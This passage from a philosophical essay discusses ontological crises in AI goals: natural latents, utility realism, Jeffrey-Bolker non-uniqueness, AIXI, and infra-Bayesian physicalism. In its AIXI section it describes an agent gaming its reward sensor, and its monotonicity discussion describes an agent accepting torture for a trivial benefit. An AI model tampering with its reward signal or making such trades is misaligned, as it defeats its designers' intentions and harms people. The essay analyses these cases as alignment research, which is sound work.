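Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of the gas in two distant corners of a room. Measuring either corner gives a very good estimate of the temperature, so redundancy approximately holds. Given the temperature, the exact arrangement of molecules in one corner provides almost no information about the other, so mediation approximately holds too.

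The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Alice's variable equals some function of X₁ and also some function of X₂. Once we know the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two functions are too. But the functions always have the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. The value of Bob's variable therefore determines the value of Alice's.

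The guarantee also requires redundancy, which means that Alice's variable can be determined from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once we know X₁. If Alice's variable must be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁. The same argument applies to X₂.

For an example without redundancy, suppose Alice explains the readings of two thermometers by whether the room is warm. Each thermometer is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Bob makes the same predictions, but his latent variable is the first reading. Alice can't recover "the room is warm" from Bob's variable, because the reading is sometimes wrong. If there were a thousand such thermometers in each half of the room, the readings from either half would be enough to tell almost perfectly whether the room is warm,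 and the guarantee would approximately hold.

This would help de Blanc's heating agent. If classical and quantum physics make the same predictions about the corners of the room, and the quantum model fully explains how the corners are connected, the old temperature is approximately a function of the new latent variables. The agent could establish this before anyone had thought of quantum mechanics. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could also use natural latents to check whether their concepts will carry over to theories nobody has yet proposed.

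### Where the guarantee runs out

Many valued things may not be natural latents. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity has the same value whether we calculate it from X₁ or from X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity. The happiness of a distant friend might come close, since a letter and a telephone call could each reveal it, but it is hard to think of two observations that would each have told the monk whether his soul was saved.

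The agents must also agree about the relevant observations. A scientist usually adopts a new theory because some of its predictions differ from the old theory's, and a concept may matter most to the agent where they differ. Even when a translation exists, the theorem does not identify it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which natural latents.

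In practice, the conditions hold only approximately, and the error is measured as an average over cases. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times and then another thousand, and notes whether most flips in each batch were heads. Given one batch, her uncertainty about the other's result averages only 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. But almost all of this error comes from nearly fair coins, for which it approaches a full bit.

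The average uncertainty can therefore be small even when rare cases are completely uncertain. If the diamond machine's translation were settled for 999 stones in a thousand and 50-50 for the other one, the average uncertainty would be a thousandth of a bit. The doubtful stone hardly matters if the machine collects the stones it finds, but it matters a great deal if the machine can manufacture stones, especially if the doubtful kind is the easiest to make.

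### The defender's reply

A defender of propositions can accept most of this and reply that every theory of value needs a semantics, an account of what its terms refer to. The state "old cell 3" in de Blanc's corridor has meaning only because of the description attached to it. A cook who learned that some eggs came from a laboratory might wonder whether the outcome "six-egg omelet" still applied. If the relocation objection counts against propositions, it counts equally against states and outcomes.

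The defender can add that their theory does not tie this semantics to fundamental physics. As with warmth, the machine can learn later how diamonds relate to particles. It can even be uncertain about what "there are diamonds" means. Suppose it has a credence of 0.8 that its designers meant any kind of carbon and 0.2 that they meant only carbon-12. If a stone is worth 10 when it fits what they meant and nothing otherwise, a carbon-14 stone has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and a carbon-12 stone has a value of 10, and the machine has a reason to ask its designers which they meant.

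This is an effective defence of propositions, but it counts against the thesis that ontological crises come from using states. If states and propositions need the same semantics, switching from one to the other cannot supply it. Coarse states don't refer to fundamental physics either, and a designer could also include in the states uncertainty about what people meant.

Asking also works only if somebody has an answer. The machine can ask its designers what they meant, but the worshipper of Hesperus has no one else's intentions to consult and must decide what to honour. The designers may have no answer either. If Newton had built a machine to accumulate mass, he could not have told it which of the two relativistic quantities he meant.

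## Whether utility is a real quantity in the agent or a description of its preferences

Anyone who asks whether the heating agent has kept its values after a change of physics assumes that its utilities recorded something about the agent that could last or be lost. Decision theorists disagree about whether utilities do this. On the realist reading, a utility or desirability measures a state of the agent, such as the strength of a desire, that helps to explain its choices. On the representational reading, the number only summarises a preference ranking. The agent's values of 8.2 for running the heater and 3 for leaving it off would then follow from how it ranks its options, and could not explain the ranking.

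*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, which is mainly about credences, describes the disagreement as one about what explains what. Realists think an agent's credences and desires explain its preferences. Their opponents, whom the paper calls constructivists, think the agent's preferences and the theorist's conventions for representing them explain the numerical credences and utilities.

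According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices, while the "revealed preference" theory popular among economists identifies it with choices or dispositions to choose. One could therefore hold that preferences are real judgements and utility is only a convenient summary of them.

### The case for a real quantity

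Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that a preference ranking does not reveal an agent's state of mind. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires, though it is not one. Likewise, a representation theorem shows that an agent has the same preferences as a possible expected utility maximiser, but not that it has the same credences and desires.

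In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, which Meacham and Weisberg understand as dispositions to act, stay the same. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do so, yet he acts to keep her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg point out that ruling out such a state of mind as impossible requires a claim about psychology that is not part of the theorem.

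Meacham and Weisberg also note that beliefs and desires are connected to much besides preference, including fear, anger and memory. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. But Meacham and Weisberg think psychologists have to find out whether the notion of numerical utility is viable, and they do not conclude that such utilities exist.

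Other realists are more confident. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) describes Franz Dietrich and Christian List's view that credences and utilities are mental states because they play the roles of belief and desire in explanations of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* similarly suggest that if an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility pattern, the best explanation may be that credences and desires of that kind produced them.

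### The case for a summary

The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that numbers that are not probabilities can also represent the same preferences. His example replaces each credence p with 9p + 1. The heating agent's credence of 0.7 in a cold night becomes 7.3, and its 0.3 in a mild night becomes 3.7. The new rule for evaluating an act multiplies each utility by the new credence, subtracts the utility, and adds up the results. Running the heater now scores (7.3 × 10 − 10) + (3.7 × 4 − 4) = 73.8, and leaving it off scores 27. These are nine times the old values of 8.2 and 3, so the agent's choices are the same.

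A realist has to say whether the two sets of numbers describe different minds. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* recommends a form of structural realism on which they describe the same mind. Length works similarly. We normally add the lengths of two rods placed end to end, but we could replace each length m with 10ᵐ and multiply instead, without changing any facts about the rods. On this view, a new credence scale expresses the same beliefs if we can convert each old number into a new one by a single rule and adjust the rest of the theory to match. This seems a reasonable answer to Zynda's example, though it doesn't cover every alternative representation.

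Thoma's case for the representational reading rests on how people choose. Decision theory requires outcomes to be described in detail, such as drinking coffee on a morning when one is not running late and there is enough left for a flatmate. People usually explain a choice by something less specific, such as liking the taste of coffee. Someone can sensibly drink coffee for that reason without ever forming an attitude to the detailed outcome. If utilities merely summarise choices, the theory can apply to this person without attributing such an attitude to them. Economists and biologists can also apply it to rats and pigeons, whatever goes on in the animals' minds.

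This argument is strongest against theories that assign utility to detailed outcomes. In Jeffrey's theory, "I drink coffee" can also have a desirability, but that number is an average over the different ways it could be true, not a measure of how much someone likes the taste. Thoma thinks people's ordinary, coarse desires explain their choices, and that a theorist can infer these desires from a pattern of preferences.

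In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) argues that the realist reading is preferable for describing agents, while the representational reading is indispensable for judging how they ought to choose. An ontological crisis involves both tasks, since we want to know what happens to the agent's values and what it should value next.

### What happens when the ontology changes

For a realist, an ontological crisis means that something stored in the agent has lost its input, and someone has to reconnect it. This is literally true of Dai's robot. In a person, the stored thing might be a desire. The monk who has stopped believing in souls may be indifferent between all his options and still grieve for his salvation. A realist can say that the monk still has the desire, though it has lost its object, and that it might attach to something else.

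A strict representationalist thinks there is nothing to translate, because the monk had one set of preferences before the discovery and has another now, and a theorist can find a utility function for each. If preferences are just choices, the monk can't be without them for long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this interpretation, an agent can automatically compare any two options, assuming it must choose between them. If the monk goes to bed because he can't think what else to do, that choice still counts as a preference.

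Representationalists still need to know the agent's ontology. Thoma concedes that a theorist must describe options to fit what the agent believes or perceives about them. Suppose an agent treats the fan heater and the heated floor as interchangeable until it learns to distinguish two kinds of warmth, then always chooses the fan heater. A theorist who described both options as "warm room" throughout would find the choices inconsistent. The theorist can remove the inconsistency by describing the options as the agent now sees them, but must first notice that the agent's ontology has changed.

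The difficult question is then why the later preferences should count as faithful to the earlier ones. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports a related objection. If utility only measures preference, and preference is whatever choice reveals, the theory can require an agent's preferences to be consistent but cannot restrict what it chooses in a novel situation. An agent that adopts a new ontology faces many such situations.

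A representationalist could require the new ranking to agree with the old one wherever both rank the same options. This requirement helps with familiar cases, but it puts no limit on how the diamond machine values carbon-14 stones, because the machine's old ranking did not distinguish them from other diamonds.

In Dietrich and List's framework, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an agent's preferences depend on the properties it perceives its options to have, so a theorist can represent the agent's reasons as well as its rankings. If the machine had preferred diamonds because they were hard, an equally hard carbon-14 stone would be just as good, and a ranking that ignored it would not reflect that reason. But the theorist is then relying on more than the ranking. The framework also works only if the relevant property still makes sense in the new ontology. The monk preferred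 prayer because he thought it helped to save his soul, and he no longer believes that any act can do that.

### Four combinations

Whether utility is real is a separate question from whether it belongs to states or propositions, so there are four possible combinations of answers.

| | Value belongs to states | Value belongs to propositions |
|---|---|---|
| **Realist** | The agent contains a function on states, which has no values for the new ones | The agent contains attitudes to propositions, some of which survive the change |
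| **Representational** | Savage's theorem gives the old and new preferences a function each | Bolker's theorem gives the old and new preferences a pair of measures each |

The thesis that ontological crises are an artifact of fixed states is strongest if utility is a real quantity in the agent, but it then becomes a claim about agent design. If de Blanc's agent really contains a function on classical states, a theorist who redescribes its goal in terms of propositions has described another agent. The crisis results from how the original agent was designed, and the useful conclusion is that designers should build the next one differently.

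A realist who thinks agents value propositions can expect fewer crises. An agent can still value "the room is warm" after learning that there are two kinds of warmth. Demski seems close to this position, since he finds it easier to believe that people have expectations about propositions than that they have a utility function. However, the agent's attitude can still lose its object, as the monk's did, or the agent may be unable to tell what the object is, as with mass in relativity.

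The representational row counts against the thesis more directly. Someone who reads Savage as many economists do can keep utility on states and still have no old function to translate, because the function was never part of the agent. This removes the translation problem without a move to propositions. The same is true for someone who reads Bolker's theorem this way. Both must still say what would make the new preferences faithful to the old ones, and choosing between states and propositions does not answer that.

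### One ranking, several sets of numbers

The choice between these readings matters more when utility is defined on propositions than when it is defined on states, because by Bolker's theorem several combinations of credence and desirability can fit the same preferences. This was the case for the agent that cared only about whether the room was warm. Suppose this agent's algebra also contains propositions about a series of fair coin tosses, and the agent is indifferent to how the coins land. One description gives "cold" and "warm" credences of 0.5 each and desirabilities of 0 and 1. Another gives them credences of 0.25 and 0.75 and desirabilities of 0 and 2/3. The table compares the two descriptions, with "heads" referring to the first toss.

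| Proposition | Desirability, first description | Desirability, second description |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | 0 |
| Cold, or warm with heads | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Cold or warm (certain) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Warm, or cold with heads | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Warm | 1 | 0.67 |

The order is the same in both columns and would stay the same if every other proposition in the algebra were included. An observer could not tell from choices based on this ranking whether the agent thinks warmth is as likely as cold or three times as likely.

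The alternatives to a value measure V and credences P are, as before, the pairs V′ = aV + bP and P′ = cV + dP with ad − bc > 0. Broome spells out what keeps P′ a positive probability measure: cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is the certain proposition, and cV(A) + dP(A) must be positive for every possible proposition A. Dividing V′ by P′ gives the new desirabilities:

Des′(A) = (a × Des(A) + b)/(c × Des(A) + d).

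The second description uses a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 1/2, which turns a desirability of x into x/(x + 1/2). In general, the new desirability rises with the old one because its rate of increase, (ad − bc)/(c × Des(A) + d)², is positive. Credence and desirability change together unless c is 0, in which case the credences stay the same and only the zero point and unit of desirability change, as in Savage's theory.

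Bolker called this "weird" uniqueness in his 1998 talk and described it geometrically. Unless the agent is indifferent between all propositions, the combinations of V and P form a plane. Any combination that is positive for every possible proposition can serve as a probability measure once it is rescaled to total 1. The agent's credences are therefore unique if all the positive combinations are multiples of a single measure, but many measures are possible if the positive combinations spread over part of the plane.

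How intense a desire appears can depend on the description. Suppose an agent's desirabilities come as close as we like to 1 but never reach it. A permitted transformation turns x into x/(1 − x), so 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become 1, 9 and 99, and the scale no longer has an upper bound. Broome concludes that unbounded desirability need not mean extreme desirability.

The structural realist's answer to Zynda doesn't work here. In the warm room, two credences of 0.5 become 0.25 and 0.75, and no rule that converts credences one at a time can turn 0.5 into both. By the structural realist's standard, then, the two descriptions attribute different beliefs to the agent, so at most one of them is right. A representationalist will say instead that they describe one ranking equally well.

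A comment under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* treats the non-uniqueness as a form of imprecision built into the framework. Someone undecided about two kinds of warmth is imprecise in a different way, because their permissible functions differ on which device to use, whereas Bolker's alternatives all represent the same preferences.

### Learning and looking ahead

The two descriptions continue to agree when the agent learns something by conditionalisation. Once it learns E, the new desirability of A is

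V(A and E)/P(A and E) = Des(A and E).

The agent therefore ranks A above B after learning E exactly when it already ranked "A and E" above "B and E". Since the two descriptions gave the same rankings before the agent learned E, they also give the same rankings afterwards. For example, if the agent rules out the case where the room is cold and the coin landed tails, its credence that the room is warm rises to 0.67 on the first description and 0.86 on the second, but its preferences are the same on both.

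The rule of keeping old credences in proportion when a new possibility appears also passes this test, but the credence of the new possibility can then depend on its value. Suppose the first description gives the new possibility a credence of 0.2 and reduces cold and warm to 0.4 each. On the second description, the credences of cold and warm stay in the ratio of 1 to 3, and the new possibility has a credence of about 0.11 if it is as bad as cold and about 0.27 if it is as good as warmth. On the representational reading, then, an agent cannot first decide how likely an unfamiliar possibility is and only later decide how good it is, because its preferences do not separate the two decisions.

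The refinement reflection principle sets the present value of an act equal to its expected later value. As it stands, whether an agent satisfies it can depend on which description of the agent's preferences is used. Suppose that, under the first description, the agent values heating the room at 0.5 and thinks it is equally likely to settle later on 0 or 1. The average is 0.5, so the agent satisfies the principle. Under the second, the present value is still 0.5, but the possible later values are 0 and 2/3. Their average with the same weights is 1/3, so the agent appears to violate the principle although no preference has changed.

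Changing the weights to 1/4 and 3/4 would save the principle by bringing the average back to 0.5. This is legitimate if "I will settle on 0" and "I will settle on 1" are propositions in the agent's algebra, and if the agent already values heating in each case as it expects to value it later. The principle then becomes an instance of Jeffrey's equation, and the weights are the agent's credences given that it heats the room, so the transformation changes them too.

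However, these weights may then differ between acts. Suppose that leaving the room unheated is worth 0.5 whatever the agent settles on, and that on the first description its choice of act gives it no information about its later values. On the second description, its credence that it will settle on 1 is 3/4 if it heats the room and 1/2 if it does not. Steele and Stefánsson's version of reflection uses the same credences for every act, so it holds on the first description and fails on the second. Anyone who wants to impose it has to say which credences are really the agent's.

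### Joyce's and Bradley's remedies

Joyce acknowledges that critics have held this lack of uniqueness against Jeffrey's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the theory is right not to derive a unique set of beliefs from reasonable conditions on preference, and that Savage derives one only by imposing conditions that are too strong. Joyce holds that belief needs its own axioms, which govern how an agent ranks propositions by its confidence in them. Suitable axioms of this kind, together with Bolker's, make the credences unique and leave only the zero point and unit of desirability undetermined.

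In the warm room, a single comparison is enough to tell which description is correct. If the agent is as confident of cold as of warmth, it is the first. This remedy suits realists, who think the agent's confidence is a fact apart from its preferences, but it is less attractive to those who accept only preferences as evidence. Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* distinguishes measuring beliefs through their relations to one another from measuring them through their role in choice. Joyce's remedy adds the first kind of measurement to a theory built on the second.

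Richard Bradley keeps preference as the only evidence, but his 1998 paper *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals* lets the agent also have preferences about conditionals, such as "if the night is cold, the heater runs". The probability of a conditional equals the agent's credence in the second part given the first, a rule associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams. Bradley proves that rational preferences over this larger set also determine unique credences, and desirabilities that are unique except for their zero point and unit. Conditionals seem to supply some of the information that Savage obtained from bets, since an agent can compare getting a prize if one thing is true with getting it if another is.

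Preferences whose desirabilities are unbounded above and below need neither remedy, but Broome finds it unclear what is special about them. They have no best or worst proposition, but some bounded preferences lack these too.

Joyce's and Bradley's remedies apply to an agent at one time, and neither connects its desirabilities before and after a change of ontology. The zero point and unit are still arbitrary, so two agents with the same preferences may not value the options equally. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people rank holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff the same way, with Cardiff best. Both think Bangkok is exactly as good as a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. Cardiff could still be wonderful for one of them and only the least bad option for the other. The same problem arises when comparing one agent's earlier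 and later preferences. If it valued warmth at 10 before reflection and at 12 afterwards, the rise could mean that it cares more about warmth or that the theorist has changed the unit.

A theorist could link the two scales by assuming that certain values have not changed. Two propositions of different desirability are enough if the credences are unique, and three are enough under Bolker's looser rule. The monk does not have even two, because everything still possible for him is equally good. For the agent that divided warmth into two kinds, the theorist could use "the room is warm" and "the room is not warm", but this assumes that warmth as a whole is worth what it was before. Someone who has realised that only the warmth of fireplaces ever mattered to them would reject that assumption.

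## Keeping a utility function by choosing a domain that does not change

An agent can replace its model of the world without an ontological crisis if its utility function depends only on things that appear in every model it might adopt. Having a utility function is therefore not enough to cause a crisis. Researchers have tried defining utility functions on the agent's own perceptions and on the results of computations.

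### Valuing what the agent perceives

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In each cycle, it chooses an action and receives a percept, which *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes as an observation together with a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate and favours the simple ones, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. It acts to maximise its expected total reward. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, other agents may get more reward in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward under these weights. Nobody could build AIXI exactly, because no program can compute its actions.

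Suppose the heating agent works this way and gets a reward of 1 for every hour in which its thermometer reads 20 degrees. One of its hypotheses describes classical atoms and another describes quantum fields. Both must predict thermometer readings for the agent to be able to test them, so both already imply an expected reward for running the heater. When the evidence favours quantum physics, the agent shifts weight to that hypothesis and keeps the same reward. De Blanc mentions AIXI because the set of possible percept sequences is a part of the agent's ontology that stays the same.

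*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalizes the goal from reward to any continuous utility function on histories, which are complete records of the agent's actions and percepts. For example, the heating agent could prefer steady readings to fluctuating ones.

This extension raises a question about value that the original model answered implicitly. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. One can read this as a chance that the agent dies, or as the hypothesis failing to predict the rest. If it means death, someone has to assign a value to histories that end.

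In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky one with a reward of 2. Each risky action has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards in successive cycles are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If everything after the end counts as 0, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from every reward would not change the agent's preferences if histories could not end. Here, however, it makes playing safe worth −2 and taking the risk worth −1/3, so the agent prefers the action that may kill it. A utility function defined only on endless histories has no value for one that stops, much as the function in Dai's robot had no value for a world without coins.

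### What the signal leaves out

De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory for a different reason. People who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. The agent may also try to manipulate the system that produces the signal. The heating agent would get the same utility from holding its thermometer near a candle in a freezing room as from heating the room. Its goal survives the change from classical to quantum physics because it depends only on the thermometer reading.

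The set of possible percepts can also change, unless the agent always keeps the same sensors, as de Blanc assumes. If the builders replace the agent's thermometer with an infrared camera, a utility function on thermometer readings loses its inputs. *Quantum AIXI* adds that the model assumes classical information and objective histories, and therefore a single fact about what the agent has perceived.

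A hypothesis about physics must also include rules that translate physical states into percepts. Kosoy calls these bridge rules, and she thinks they distort an agent's beliefs. In *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan 2022), a podcast interview, she imagines throwing a towel over an AI's camera. "All pixels are black" is a very simple event in terms of percepts, so the AI would take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever it happens. In terms of physics, the event is complicated and unimportant, and the hypothesis is absurd.

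### Valuing computations

Kosoy's alternative describes the world from the outside, with the agent as one part of it. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) first consider a utility function on physical states. Each physical theory has its own states, so each would need a map from its states to the ontology in which the agent's values make sense, as in de Blanc's proposal. They reject this because the map would be another bridge rule. A hypothesis could add, with little extra complexity, that a constant of nature doubles if all paperclips are red. They instead assign value to the computations that physical processes carry out.

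The theory replaces single probabilities with sets of them. Suppose an agent knows only that a bent coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. It judges each option by its lowest expected utility across this range. It therefore values a ticket worth 10 on heads at 3 and a ticket worth 10 on tails at 4, and prefers a certain 5 to either. An agent with a single credence of 0.45 in heads would value the tails ticket at 5.5 and prefer it to the certain 5.

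Kosoy wants this caution because an agent that is part of the world cannot contain a complete model of it. Suppose an agent sees one binary digit a day. The digits on even days follow a simple law, but the agent does not know what governs those on odd days. If it treats the odd-day digits as fair coin tosses when only a third of them are ones, this error can prevent it from learning the law for even days. An agent that uses a set of probability distributions need not assume any particular pattern for the odd days.

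Each hypothesis in the theory combines beliefs about physics with beliefs about what programs output. The physical states can differ between hypotheses, but the programs are always the same. Let Γ be the set of all ways to assign an output to every program under consideration. The agent doesn't know which assignment is correct, because it cannot run every program.

According to Kosoy, the universe runs a program when the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose a pocket calculator is working out 17 × 23. If the answer were 401 instead of 391, the display would show 401, so this world runs the multiplication. If nothing would look different, an agent has no reason to think the program is running. The test only works if the agent is uncertain about the output, because an agent that is certain has no second case to compare.

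The utility function takes a pair (y, α), where y is the correct assignment of outputs and α is the set of assignments that the physical world does not rule out. A program is running if every assignment in α gives it the same output. (Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of utilities, which makes no difference here.) The pair does not include physical states.

### One goal under two physical theories

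Suppose an agent wants two chess programs to play a certain game. Program P plays the game and outputs the winner, which the agent doesn't know. The agent assigns a value of 10 to P running and 0 to P not running, and it can switch on a machine. Under the agent's old theory, the machine has a pointer that shows the winner, but under its new theory there are no pointers, only two patterns in a field that imperfectly reflect the result.

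| | Old theory | New theory |
|---|---|---|
| If White wins | pointer left: 1 | pattern A: 0.9, pattern B: 0.1 |
| If Black wins | pointer right: 1 | pattern A: 0.1, pattern B: 0.9 |
| Overlap between the two cases | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lowest probability that P runs | 1 | 0.8 |
| Value of switching the machine on | 10 | 8 |

The overlap is the sum, over all physical states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Kosoy and Appel prove that in a case like this, the highest probability that the program is not running equals the overlap. If the agent leaves the machine off, the physical state does not depend on the game under either theory, and that option is worth 0.

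The agent uses the same utility function throughout and never has to decide which pattern counts as a pointer to the left, but it needs beliefs about how the patterns depend on the game. Kosoy would let it start with a prior that allows any connection between physics and programs, then narrow this down through experience. Like Demski's agent, which learned how warmth depends on a quantum condition, this agent can discover how its goal is linked to the new physics, and can be wrong about it.

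*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* tries this with a real theory. It gives every measurable quantity its standard quantum probabilities and leaves the correlations between quantities unspecified. A policy's expected loss can then differ from its loss on the textbook account, in which each observation collapses the quantum state, but a weaker relation between the two holds in the long run if the agent can always get from any situation to any other. This is encouraging for de Blanc's example of a move to quantum physics. However, the losses in this test depend on the agent's own actions and observations, so the test doesn't show how an agent that cares about diamonds or warm rooms would fare.

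### A preference the theory forbids

Kosoy names the monotonicity principle as the main caveat to her theory. Under this principle, running more programs can never make an outcome worse.

Suppose a program S simulates a person in agony, and an agent assigns a value of −10 if S runs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's description of the world may leave out fine detail, and something in that detail might be running S. In the original theory, the agent can therefore never be certain that S is not running. Since it evaluates every option by the worst case, it assigns −10 to all of them.

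David Matolcsi, in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, describes what such an agent would do if torturing a new person for a hundred years earned a child an ice cream. Suppose the torture is worth −10 and the ice cream 1. If the agent accepts, the worst case is −10 + 1 = −9. If it refuses, the worst case is that the torture is happening somewhere anyway and there is no ice cream, which is worth −10, so the agent accepts. This result also depends on the assumption that running the same program a second time makes nothing worse. Kosoy defends that assumption by asking whether a computer with thicker wires, or one that checks every step twice, would contain more copies of a mind.

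The principle has other strange consequences. It implies that the destruction of the whole universe is always the worst possible outcome, that creating another, disconnected world can never be bad, and that a selfish agent must rank its own death last.

This restriction comes from how the theory handles changes of ontology. Kosoy and Appel require that a finer description of the world only narrow down what the agent already thought possible. If a coarse description could rule out S, a finer one might show that S was running after all, which would violate the requirement. The agent therefore always keeps a catch-all for whatever finer descriptions might reveal, and always assumes the worst about it. The policymaker considering solar radiation management, by contrast, had some choice about how bad to assume the unforeseen effects might be. In a reply to Matolcsi, Kosoy conjectured that the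 requirement about finer descriptions is important for learning, but said that nobody knows whether it is necessary.

Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses. They think the most plausible is that humans are not the kind of agent the theory describes, and the least plausible is that people should accept the principle and its consequences. They also argue that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's goals would rarely go badly wrong, because it would usually have no incentive to create bad worlds alongside good ones. Matolcsi strongly rejects this reasoning. An agent that sees no loss in starting S would do so in exchange for an ice cream, and it seems too dangerous to rely on nobody ever offering it one.

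### Removing the restriction

Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, presents a later version of the theory that drops the principle, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The original rule for working out which programs run keeps every possibility consistent with the agent's beliefs, including those in which extra programs run unseen. The new rule starts from the possibilities in which the physical world contains as little information as possible about programs' outputs. Roughly, a program counts as not running unless the hypothesis requires it to run. The agent can now be certain that S is not running, so refusing the ice cream is worth 0 and accepting it is worth −9.

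The new rule has the drawback that Kosoy and Appel predicted when they considered a similar repair. Suppose an agent's physical theory describes only whether the lights in a room are on, which has nothing to do with the chess game. Under the new rule, the agent is certain that P is not running. When it adopts a finer theory that includes the pointer, it finds that P was running all along. Under the old rule, its earlier beliefs would have allowed for that possibility.

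Ogren gives an even simpler case, where the physical world has only one possible state. An agent that knows nothing about a program's output is certain that the program is not running. If the agent becomes convinced that the output is 1, it has to conclude that the program is running, even though its beliefs about physics have not changed.

Being surprised by a finer description is a much smaller fault than being unable to object to agony, but it means the newer theory gives up part of what made the original attractive as an account of ontological change. According to Ogren, the largest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory. Researchers have not yet proved bounds on how much such an agent loses while learning what world it is in.

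### What makes the domain safe

De Blanc's agent faces an ontological crisis because its utility function is defined on a model of the world that it may later have reason to give up. Having a utility function does not by itself cause such crises, and neither does fixing its domain in advance. AIXI and Kosoy's agent both fix the domain at least as firmly as de Blanc's agent does, and both keep their utility functions through a change of physics. The thesis is therefore more defensible as a claim about utility functions that depend on a revisable model.

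A permanent domain also makes it simple to say whether an agent has kept its values after a discovery. It has, because its utility function is still the same function. Ogren points out that one can also compare two agents' values by comparing their utility functions, because all agents in the theory have utility functions with the same domain. In AIXI, by contrast, the domain depends on each agent's sensors and actions.

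This approach depends on the domain being permanent. When asked how the theory solves ontology identification, Kosoy answered that it does so "by asserting" that facts about computations are the correct ontology. There are good reasons to think these facts are a safer choice than atoms. A program's output is a mathematical fact, so it is the same in a classical universe and a quantum one. In addition, mathematicians in the 1930s proposed several very different definitions of computation, which turned out to cover exactly the same functions.

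Still, an agent might discover a physical process that no program can reproduce. If it came to care about that process, Γ could not represent it. The more immediate weakness is the definition of running a program, which researchers have already revised once. Given the same physics and utilities, an agent using the 2021 rule starts S, but an agent using the 2025 rule does not.

Whether a program is running may also depend on the observer. If a hypothesis includes a fact about a program's output, the theory automatically counts that fact as present in the physical world. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the world, so the world does contain the fact once the agent has learned it. They consider the question unsettled and think it deserves a more formal theory.

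### Stating human goals as computations

To express a goal about diamonds, Kosoy and Appel first choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition. They then treat a history containing diamonds as real if the universe runs a program that simulates that history under the chosen physics. Definitions based on classical physics and on a simple form of quantum mechanics might disagree in some universes, which Kosoy and Appel consider "simply a matter of definition". The designers would therefore still have to decide whether carbon-14 counts, but they would do so while writing the program.

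The chosen programs may also fail to match the actual world. If the designers define diamonds by a classical simulation and the universe is quantum, it is an open question whether an ordinary diamond runs that simulation. If it doesn't, mining diamonds is worthless to the agent. The agent might do better to build a computer and simulate a classical diamond, which, under the theory, counts as a real one. The utility function would be well defined, but the agent would be no more useful than the earlier machine that worked for an imagined universe of atoms.

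Some human preferences do not fit the theory. Filan asked Kosoy about a quantum universe that contains a simulation of a classical world, and a classical universe that contains a simulation of a quantum world. She agreed that an agent of this kind could not prefer one to the other. It also could not want chairs if physics is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy suggests that people may find this liberating because they would not have to worry about whether they live in a simulation. But someone who wants to save a particular forest would probably not accept a perfect simulation of it instead, and the monk would have to specify what program a saved soul runs.

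Kosoy and Appel are more optimistic. They think most of what people value concerns people and social life, and that a utility function could be based on some "theory of people" implicit in the human brain, so nobody would necessarily have to write it down. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes Physicalist Superimitation, a hypothetical method by which an AI would learn its user's values within this framework. That might work well for a user whose concepts are clear enough to determine which computations they care about. But the implicit theory of people held by the believer in ghosts includes their ancestors' ghosts, and an AI that learned it accurately might simulate those ghosts.
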